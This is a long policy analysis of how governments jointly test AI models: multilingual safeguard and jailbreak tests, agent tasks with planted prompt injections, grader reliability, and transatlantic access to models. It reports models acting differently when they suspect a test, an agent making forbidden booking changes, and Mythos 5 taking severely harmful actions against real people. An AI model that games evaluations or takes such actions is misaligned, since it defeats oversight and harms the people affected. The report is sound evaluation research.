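For the February 2025 exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were requests for help with crimes or with breaches of privacy or copyright, and others were jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages on its own platform, Moonshot. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different set-ups as a check. Another AI model graded the answers, and reviewers at each institute then went over them in the languages they knew.

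*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports an average share of acceptable answers of 85.1 per cent for one model and 73.7 per cent for the other, but doesn't reveal which model got which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Jailbreaks were the most effective at getting past them, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaks.

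The grading model's performance may matter more for future tests, since automated grading makes testing on this scale affordable. Its grades differed from human reviewers' more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9 per cent of the time in Japanese. Usually the tested model had opened its answer with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test, and the tested model gave practical advice and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grading model accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer did not.

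Canada's reviewers found that one prompt, meant to test respect for copyright, didn't work in Canada. It used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright had expired there in 2016, so helping was legal. A foreign test result can therefore be useless at home even when the foreign testers ran the test correctly.

In the cyber part of the exercise, Britain gave Mistral Large the 40 hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark and 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no success rates for either benchmark. Agreeing on prompts and software in advance saved much of the investigation that the first exercise had required.

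### Agents, and tests that break

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools to use. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but required the agent to read a file containing an attacker's hidden instruction, or were vague enough that a careless agent might send a password to the wrong person.

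Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. These pass rates do not measure safety alone, because an agent could fail either by doing harm or by being unable to use its tools on a harmless task, which happened about 30 per cent of the time in English. Incompetence could also make a model look safer. The smaller model protected sensitive information better in Farsi than in English, and Canada's analysts suspected that its Farsi was too poor for it to follow the attackers' instructions. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved.

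Grading was also harder. The two grading models' grades differed from human grades 23 and 28 per cent of the time on average, usually because they were too lenient.

The UK led the cyber part. Only three members ran these tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Testers from the UK, Australia and the European AI Office tested two open-weight models on Cybench and a second, easier set of hacking tasks, changing one setting at a time to see which ones affected the results. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any setting did.

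The testers also found that some tests were faulty. A keyword search of the failed attempts found signs of technical problems in the test environment in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. In one task, the instructions referred to "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py". This mistake caused four failures in ten attempts, so a government that looked only at the final score would have underestimated the model.

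The write-up of the tests contained an error. In their statistical analysis, Seah and colleagues found that Model E got worse as testers raised its "temperature", a setting that makes output more random, while Model F was unaffected. Their closing recommendations swapped the two models, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeated the error. The detailed results support the original finding. The error is small, but a government relying on the summary would have adjusted the wrong model.

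### Who ran the models?

In all three exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the recorded roles of all ten members and found that all except Canada and Kenya had run a model at least once. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring method. The published records may be incomplete, and Canada's inclusion among the exceptions suggests that national wealth doesn't fully explain which members ran models.

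Adan and colleagues are mainly concerned with fairness, since a country can contribute to a test without controlling it. But their findings also matter for mutual recognition. A government that can't rerun a test has to take a foreign result on trust, and the automated graders in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers could catch errors in Kiswahili but did not control the grader.

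### Did the United States withdraw?

Rost argues that the Network "has frayed as the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments" and its coordinating role is "increasingly nominal". The participant lists partly support this. The United States co-led the first exercise, had a minor role in the second, and was the only member missing from the third. The third exercise did use CAISI's version of Cybench, but that version was publicly available.

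The United States reduced its part in joint testing but did not withdraw from the Network, and it continued to work on methods. CAISI hosted the members' meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the Network still listed the United States as a member in July 2026. The Network's 2026 guidance draws heavily on a NIST draft and cites a joint paper by UK AISI and CAISI on analysing test logs. The United States has had no obvious chance to return to joint testing, since Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise published by October 2026.

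### From joint tests to written guidance

At the San Diego meeting, members dropped "safety" from the Network's name and made the science of measurement its focus. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain was the new coordinator, and the United States had been the first chair, according to NIST's launch announcement. The new focus was probably easier for the American government to support. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) justified taking part as a way to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

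Members published what they agreed on in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points:

1. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it.
2. They should report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work.
3. They should aim for either a model's best performance or its typical performance, depending on the purpose.
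4. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
5. They should report each evaluation separately.
6. Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
7. Results should come with estimates of uncertainty and should hold outside the test.
8. Tests should take account of different languages and cultures.

Few scientists would object to any of these, which is partly why ten governments could sign up to them. The harder issues are among the five open questions: whether evaluators should begin with a theory of how a capability could lead to harm, what they should do first when money and time are short, how much they should publish, how flexible a standard report template should be, and how to test a complete product rather than the model inside it.

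By July, three members had each published an answer to one question, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France advised evaluators to start from the decision their work will inform, and Singapore wrote about testing complete products. Canada's answer, about what to publish, bears most directly on aligning the partnerships. Its institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for details such as cyber or biological test questions and successful jailbreaks. The exception is sensible, but it covers much of the evidence another government would need to check a finding about a dangerous capability.

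### What the guidance covers and leaves out

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice guide for third-party evaluators, many of which will be private firms. It covers benchmarks that others have written and that software can grade.

Much of the guide's advice matches problems that arose in the joint exercises. Evaluators should start with small trial runs, keep full logs, compare an automated grader with human judgement on a sample of answers, and record whether a model's safeguards were on. During elicitation, they should not refine their prompts on the questions used for the final score, because the prompts may fit those questions too closely. With a benchmark of 100 questions, an evaluator might use 3 to explore how the model behaves, 75 to refine the prompts, and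 the remaining 22 only once, for the final score.

The list of what it leaves out is long:

- tests of agents, although the Network notes that much of its advice applies to them too
- safeguard testing, including deliberate attempts to break a model's protections
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something compared with, say, an internet search
- expert assessments of specialised skills, and tests of how a model tends to behave
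- the design of new evaluations
- the interpretation of results

This excludes most of the tests governments care about. Realistic hacking tests use agents. Evaluators need uplift studies or expert judgement to find out whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Research on loss of control depends on tests of behaviour. The Network's second and third exercises were mainly about safeguards and agents, so its written guidance fits the 2024 school maths test better than any later joint test. Members plan to work on agents next.

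Because the guide leaves out interpretation, two institutes that follow it could still disagree about whether the same score is worrying.

### How far up the ladder?

The Network has clearly reached the first level of alignment, exchanging information, and has partly reached the second, shared methods, for the simplest kind of test. It reached the third, joint testing, three times, mostly with models that anyone could download. The US–UK tests covered unreleased models, but each institute ran its own. None of this work involved several governments running the same test on a model before its release.

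The joint tests show hints of the fourth rung, accepting foreign evidence. In the second exercise, most members relied on another government's evidence by analysing answers that Singapore had generated, without running the models themselves. But no decision depended on that evidence, and the Network told readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was unsafe or suitable for release. The published work gives no sign that any government has used a partner's result in place of its own test. The joint tests did not attempt the two highest rungs, shared verdicts and common thresholds.

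The strongest reason to think the Network is becoming nominal is the timing of its exercises. Members published three in about eight months, then none in the next fifteen. Meanwhile, the most consequential testing has continued under individual agreements with companies and, in the United States, as classified work. Some members have also turned to smaller groups. The institutes of Singapore and South Korea followed up the third exercise with a study of how agents leak data in 12 routine tasks, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), and Britain and Canada formed their own partnership in 2026.

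The exercises give good support to the opposing view that governments have to agree on methods before they can use each other's results. Results from three of the best-resourced institutes initially differed by 6.5 percentage points on school maths. After eight months of further work, their graders misjudged about a quarter of agents' behaviour, and some hacking tasks could not be completed as written. It would have been reckless for the institutes to accept each other's findings on biological weapons at that stage.

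That makes "nominal" too harsh a description, but it doesn't justify the long gap between exercises. Most of what members learned about testing methods came from running a test together and finding out why it had gone wrong. If they write their guidance on agents without another joint exercise, it will rest largely on models from mid-2025 and on tests that did not include the United States.

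## Why can two evaluators reach different verdicts on the same model?

Evaluators from two governments can test the same model on the same tasks, make no mistakes, and still reach different verdicts because they allow different numbers of attempts. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each hacking task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. An evaluator who allows one attempt per task will record a success rate of about 10 per cent. A second evaluator allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so this evaluator will record about 65 per cent. If both governments call a model dangerous once it scores 50 per cent, the first will clear this model and the second won't.

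Two evaluators can reach different verdicts on the same model because they give it different numbers of attempts at each task. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pools about fifteen cyber benchmarks. UK AISI's results there are averages over single attempts, while Anthropic's benchmark allows eight attempts and OpenAI's allow 12 or 16. The single-attempt figure is the better guide if a failed attack would alert the defenders, but an attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed will do much better than that figure suggests.

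The arithmetic depends on the attempts being independent and the tasks being equally hard. If the model always solved the same tenth of the tasks and never the rest, it would score 10 per cent however many attempts it had. To convert one evaluator's score into the other's, an official therefore needs the results for each task, not only the average.

### Effort and tools

Evaluators also differ in how long they let a model work, usually measured in tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes the effect on a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models on the institute's narrow cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Another of the institute's tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated network attack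 that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have accurately reported that every model failed.

Extra compute raises scores more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six models given far larger compute budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, ten times the usual budget added about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied a lot between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, repeated submissions raised the score by 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they didn't.

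In the Network's third joint exercise, one model hit the token limit in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts at the harder hacking tasks, according to Seah and colleagues. Raising the limit barely helped, so the model probably couldn't have used more tokens well. But AISI found that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones. If governments agree on a fixed compute budget, they will need to keep raising it, or they will increasingly underestimate new models.

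A model's score also depends on the software around it, called a scaffold or harness, which gives the model tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. Developers may be better at bringing out their own models' abilities. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, found that developers' published scores on coding tests were 2 to 4 points higher than the best open-source results, and attributed the gap to the scaffold.

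*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found smaller effects. Changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, and most of the differences could have been chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40, so an evaluator with a tight token budget might see a large difference between scaffolds that would nearly disappear with a larger budget. Evaluators also can't apply a standard correction, because the influence of the scaffold depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, and its estimates ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement.

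### The same name, a different model

In spring 2026, observers disagreed about whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI traced part of the dispute to the existence of two versions of Mythos Preview. Some tests had used an early internal version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. It was the only model to complete Cooling Tower, another of UK AISI's simulated networks, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

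Safeguards can cause even larger differences. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its filters intercepted questions that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Depending on the settings, the system either refused to answer or passed the question to an older, weaker model. The testing company Vals AI scored the results in two ways, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second among all models with 93.18 per cent when the weaker model's answers counted, but 94th with 55.56 per cent when each refusal counted as a failure.

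The problem continued with the next version. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the older models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks in the benchmark SRE Bench, and that counting those tasks as failures cut the score from 22.90 to 10.69 per cent. Another testing company, Artificial Analysis (2026), had counted the weaker model's answers in its scores for Fable 5. None of these figures measures what the model could do with its safeguards off, which government testers often want to know. Evaluators using Claude Code also had to search a separate log to see which model had answered, so a careless evaluator could have credited Fable 5 with another model's work.

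### Graders and worn-out questions

In the Network's joint exercises, AI graders often disagreed with human ones. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found that an AI grader can also be highly consistent and still wrong. The study used 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which an AI agent could change airline bookings or shop orders. An AI grader read each transcript, and a separate check compared the final database with the correct one. When the grader assessed the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time, but it agreed with the database check in only 56.2 per cent of conversations.

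Human reviewers confirmed 11 cases in which the agent had made a change that the company's rules forbade, such as cancelling a booking the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed at least 10 of them, and a stronger judge passed 6. When Im gave the stronger judge the company's rules, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly. If two institutes used the same judge, they would probably agree with each other and miss the same failures. This is less of a problem for hacking tests, because software can check whether the model obtained a hidden piece of text. Advice on making a pathogen has to be judged by a human or an AI.

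Evaluators can also disagree because some use old benchmarks that are saturated, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI found that many of the first comparisons between GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview used nearly saturated tests, and that the gap became clear only when harder tests appeared. Evaluators using the old tests could reasonably have judged the two models equal.

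A leaked benchmark overstates the ability of models that have already seen its questions or answers. The leak may come from the testing software. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that one official scaffold for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, loads worked examples that overlap with the test. Evaluators can guard against leaks by keeping their questions private, but then a foreign government can't check whether the questions are any good.

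### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave better when it seems to recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026) looked for signs of suspicion in the written reasoning of models controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the dangerous tasks where it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of those where it didn't. This is only a correlation, and the most obviously staged dangers may also have been the easiest to avoid. Suspicion doesn't always lead to caution. In one case a model reasoned that it was in a test, guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

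Evaluators have no agreed rule for what to do when a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that it was being tested, according to the company's report, quoted in Willison (2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) says an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on another model's alignment for the same reason. Anthropic did report that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced such suspicions in about 9 per cent of transcripts from one evaluation, as *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes. Two institutes could read the same transcripts, and one might publish a reassuring result while the other published nothing. Counting remarks isn't enough to settle the matter, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

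### From a score to a verdict

Two evaluators who use identical methods can still reach different verdicts by chance. Suppose a model solves 10 of 20 independent tasks. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20), or about 0.11, so the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 22 points either side of the 50 per cent score. That is too wide to show whether the model's true success rate is above a threshold of 50 per cent. If the true rate were exactly 50 per cent and two evaluators each drew 20 tasks, they would reach opposite verdicts nearly half the time. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take about 385 tasks, which is feasible with short questions but very expensive when each task is a day-long attack on a simulated network.

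Two evaluators can get different scores for the same model even when they use the same tasks and settings. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that one model, run twice on the same 15 tasks with identical settings, scored 73.3 per cent the first time and 86.7 per cent the second, a difference of two tasks. Changing the scaffold moved scores by up to 26.7 points, but with so few tasks, some of that was probably also due to chance.

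A pass mark can turn small differences in scoring into opposite verdicts. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026) describes an AI judge that marked the same unchanged banking presentations twice. With a pass mark of 70, one presentation in one round and two in another would have passed one marking and failed the other. Any fixed pass mark has this problem, including one for a model's cyber capabilities, where the stakes are much higher. Governments could treat results near the pass mark as undecided and test further.

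The threshold also has to apply to a particular claim, and a single set of tests can support several claims. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and published the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model solved 20 of 22 small, well-defined tasks at least once. On attacks against real software and hardware, it succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, and solved none in the "elite" category. These results would alarm a government worried about routine attacks on poorly defended hospitals, but might reassure one that asked only whether the model could match the best human hackers.

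A government that recognises a foreign result therefore has to agree on the claim as well as the score. "The model scored 60 per cent" is too vague. Another government can decide whether to use a result stated as "With its filters off, 50 million tokens and no defenders present, the model completed 60 per cent of these attacks on its first attempt". The claim also determines which test conditions are appropriate. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets show what a well-funded attacker could do, while results at low budgets are more relevant to an attacker with little money.

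### When a result expires

An evaluation result applies only to the version of the model tested, with the tools and safeguards it had at the time. In a UK AISI test, Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic then tested newer models in a simulated copy of that test. Mythos 5 had taken severely harmful actions in roughly 80 per cent of simulated runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic warned that the simulation doesn't predict real-world behaviour, but a government that applied the Mythos 5 result to its successor would still have been badly wrong. Changes to safeguards are harder to notice, because a developer can adjust its filters at any time without renaming the model.

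Reassuring test results go out of date sooner than alarming ones. If testers show that a particular version of a model can break into a network, that remains true of that version. But if they fail to show it, someone with a better scaffold or more compute may succeed a month later, and falling prices will let more attackers afford larger budgets. Similarly, safeguards that withstand every known attack may fail when someone invents a new one.

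Comparisons can go out of date even when the model hasn't changed. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* recounts the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. A finding that a model is "the most capable available" may therefore hold for only a few months.

### What a portable report would contain

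A report is portable if a government that took no part in the test can tell what the result means and whether it still applies. The entries below are invented, but they show the amount of detail required.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Can find and exploit flaws in common business software without human help |
| Model | Exact version, who hosted it, dates of the test |
| Safeguards | Filters off; no fallback model; 2 refusals, counted as failures |
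| Tools | Command line and Python; no internet; version of the scaffold |
| Effort | Scores at 2.5, 10 and 50 million tokens; still rising at 50 million |
| Attempts | Ten per task, with separate figures for one attempt and for ten; no feedback |
| Tasks | 200, written privately; results for each task |
| Grading | By software; staff read 50 transcripts |
| Result | 48 per cent on the first attempt at 50 million tokens; 95 per cent interval 41 to 55 |
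| Signs of test awareness | Voiced in 3 per cent of transcripts |
| Comparison | Two older models, rerun with the same settings |
| Expiry | Any new version or change of tools; otherwise six months |

Reports often compare models poorly. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed developers' reports on 40 open-weight models and found that 22 had copied at least some of the scores for rival models from other reports, while only 8 had rerun the rivals under the same conditions. A portable report should also identify who produced each score and whether anyone else has reported the same one, as *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes. It should include the full transcripts where secrecy allows, because a reader can't spot a broken task or a lenient grader from a table of scores.

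Much of the disagreement described so far would disappear if evaluators followed common reporting rules. At little expense, they could all publish scores for one attempt and for ten, name the exact model version, and count refusals the same way. Sampling and grading errors are harder to reduce because that takes more tasks and more human reviewers, and some error will always remain.

Standardisation works less well for elicitation. The Network's guide recommends using the same scoring for every model but allows the prompts to vary, since a prompt that suits one model may get poor results from another, so scores will still depend on each team's skill. Common rules also can't make a model behave as it would outside a test, or give a government without clearance access to a classified benchmark.

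Measurements cannot determine how much risk is acceptable, so an evaluation report should keep its evidence separate from any recommendation. A government could then use the measurements without adopting the evaluator's judgement.

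## Will governments give each other access to models and results?

A foreign government can't use an evaluation report it never receives, and an institute can't check the findings without access to the model. Until September 2026, Britain seemed well placed to get both. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that UK AISI was among the very few bodies to have examined Mythos and Fable before their launch. Then the White House reportedly asked America's two leading developers to delay British testers' access.

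### The September request

Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic announced that only "a set of US organisations" could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. The announcement didn't mention a request from the US government, and early headlines presented the decision as Anthropic's own. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that the company had "declined to submit" the model, and described British fears that the US government alone would review frontier AI.

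At about the same time, OpenAI, by contrast, let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to a Cabinet Office spokesperson in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The spokesperson said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic but did not explain the missing Anthropic model. When asked about the missing model in the Commons on 9 September, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safer.

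On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official added that the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

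The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request. Neither the administration nor the companies had responded to Reuters when The Straits Times published *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and the reason for the change is unclear. In a speech the next day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Britain's AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said that UK AISI would help shape international technical standards.

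The least well-supported part of this story is which models the request affected. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days before Politico's story.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | Strong: Anthropic announced US-only access, and the institute's director acknowledged the lack of access |
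| The White House asked both companies to hold back new models | Good: an unnamed American official explained the request, and an unnamed British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg |
| Anthropic complied | Moderate: Politico reported that it appeared to have agreed; the company declined to comment |
| OpenAI complied | Unclear: it had shared GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and declined to comment on the request |
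| The request covered Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna | Weak: neither company confirmed it |
| The White House reversed the request | Moderate: the Telegraph reported it, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri later treated it as fact |

Britain probably lost access for longer than the usual figure of 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the Politico and Telegraph stories, which appeared 17 days apart, but Mythos 5.1 had come out about three weeks before the first story.

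The official's claim about a standing policy is also hard to reconcile with UK AISI's early access to Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra. The two are consistent if the policy was about who tested first and American agencies had already finished with those models. On that reading, Washington never meant to exclude Britain. But the order of testing matters a great deal when time is short. If a model is ready for testing 40 days before launch and American officials take 30 days alone with it, British officials get ten days, or none if the developer launches as soon as the Americans finish.

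Other governments could make the same argument, since they also have hospitals and banks to protect, but only one can go first. If the Network's ten members took 30 days each, one after another, the last would finish after 300 days. At the rate of progress UK AISI estimated in February, new models would by then be completing cyber tasks about four times as long as at the start.

### Why a request was enough

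As far as the public record shows, the White House didn't order the companies to do anything in September. It didn't need to, because both had seen its power in June, when Anthropic withdrew Mythos and Fable after an export control directive from the Commerce Department. One member of the House of Lords complained that the president had given the company less than 90 minutes to act. Two weeks later the US government let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

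The administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By July the government was approving both companies' lists of early-access partners, according to CNBC sources cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary.

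A developer that defied the US government in September therefore risked losing the right to sell its best product. UK AISI could offer expert testing in return for access to a model, but it had no power comparable to an export control, so a developer that disappointed the UK government risked only strained relations. A partnership without legal force depends on the developer's home government as well as on the developer.

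In 2024, Computer Weekly reported MPs' concern that developers were withholding some models from the institute. By 2026, a developer's consent was no longer enough for the institute to get access.

British MPs have since asked for more legal power. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in British policy. It also notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could still make testing a condition of sale in Britain, which would give developers a commercial reason to press the US government to allow access. If the US government refused, British customers would wait longer for the model and UK AISI would still not have it.

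A more hopeful reading is that Britain got its access back within weeks and without a new law. The institute has things Americans want, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that evaluators in the United States already use Inspect, its free testing software. But nobody outside the two governments knows whether this influenced the White House. The reported reversal removed an objection but gave Britain no right to see a model, and the administration could object again.

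When Britain loses access to models, other governments also lose what they could learn from its evaluations. After UK AISI evaluated Mythos in April, the technology secretary said many governments wanted to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Most of them have no early access of their own.

### What friendly governments still can't share

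Even when governments have good relations and agree to sharing in principle, classification is the first of several obstacles. In Executive Order 14409, the White House tells agencies to share assessments from the classified cyber benchmark with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but doesn't mention foreign governments. Even if the NSA gave London a score, British evaluators couldn't check for faults like those found in the Network's own tests, such as a wrongly named file or an overly lenient grader.

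Companies also have secrets, and the order promises developers intellectual property protection and rules on confidentiality and nondisclosure. These promises make a company more willing to hand over an unreleased model, but they also limit what an agency can pass to an ally without the company's permission. Test transcripts, for example, help a foreign evaluator find mistakes, but they may also contain a model's written reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a cheaper imitation.

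Britain's industrial policy complicates this. The minister who described UK AISI's access to Mythos also said the government was putting £500 million directly into British AI firms. An American developer might reasonably want assurances that the officials who test its models don't talk to those who invest in its rivals.

Some results would help an attacker. If a tester finds that a model can break into a common make of router, allies need the details to protect themselves, but a criminal could use the same details to break in. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If ten governments each had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent.

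Keeping the details at home is also risky, because foreign hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and an attacker may find the flaw without any leak. The order sets up a clearinghouse in which American agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, but it gives foreign governments no role. Jones reports that Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, had called Mythos "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers".

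Export and intelligence rules can block sharing even when the people involved want it. American export rules generally treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so flying a British tester to California doesn't avoid the rules. Intelligence agencies usually share material on condition that the recipient won't pass it on without the originator's consent. If the NSA gave Britain a finding on those terms, Britain would need the NSA's consent to forward it to Japan or the EU.

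The hardest obstacle to remove is a conflict of interest, because a government that tests a model for hacking ability may also want to use that ability. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones to collect intelligence. The order combines the two aims by declaring a policy of hardening American networks and cultivating "America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities".

The US government is also a customer of AI companies. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models. The White House was also preparing guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's models, even though the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk".

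This isn't improper in itself, and people who use a model for real operations may test it better. But a foreign government can't tell why American officials want a delay. If they ask for two more weeks, they may be patching hospital networks or finding out what the model can do to another country's networks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could act as an honest broker because UK AISI is not a product of either AI superpower. That is plausible up to a point, but Britain's own signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, also does both defensive and offensive work.

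### Partial ways round

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand can already share classified results through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership, which has secure systems, cleared staff and decades of practice. If they were already exchanging model evaluations, they would have little reason to announce it, so outsiders can't tell how much they share. This route excludes six of the Network's ten members, including the EU, which has the strongest legal powers over developers. A minister who receives a classified finding may also be unable to cite it in public when asking a company to delay a release.

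Exchanging cleared staff would deal with classification more directly. A British evaluator on secondment to an American agency could read the test questions, watch the runs, and tell colleagues at home whether the work was sound, without passing on any of the questions. That would be more useful than a written summary. But one visitor can't run a separate evaluation, and the host decides what the visitor sees. Another order like the one in June, which covered all non-US citizens, could end the arrangement suddenly.

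If the main fear is theft, foreign testers could work on the developer's premises, so the model never leaves the company's computers. This protects the developer's secrets better than the testers'. The company could record their test questions and, deliberately or not, train its next model on them, so no government would bring its most sensitive tests. The developer's home government could still object to the arrangement.

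The easiest thing to share is a conclusion without the test behind it, such as "this model passes our threshold". This reveals almost nothing about the test, but the ally has to take it on trust. American officials could make the conclusion more useful by also running the classified benchmark on an open-weight model that British evaluators have already studied thoroughly, and sharing both scores. If that model scored 20 per cent and the new one 60, the British would know that the new model is far better at the test, but not what the test covers.

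Canada's "selective disclosure" proposal would release more, publishing everything except the sensitive test items. According to UK AISI's summary, the exception is there because people could misuse the material, and because the questions could end up in developers' training data and spoil the test.

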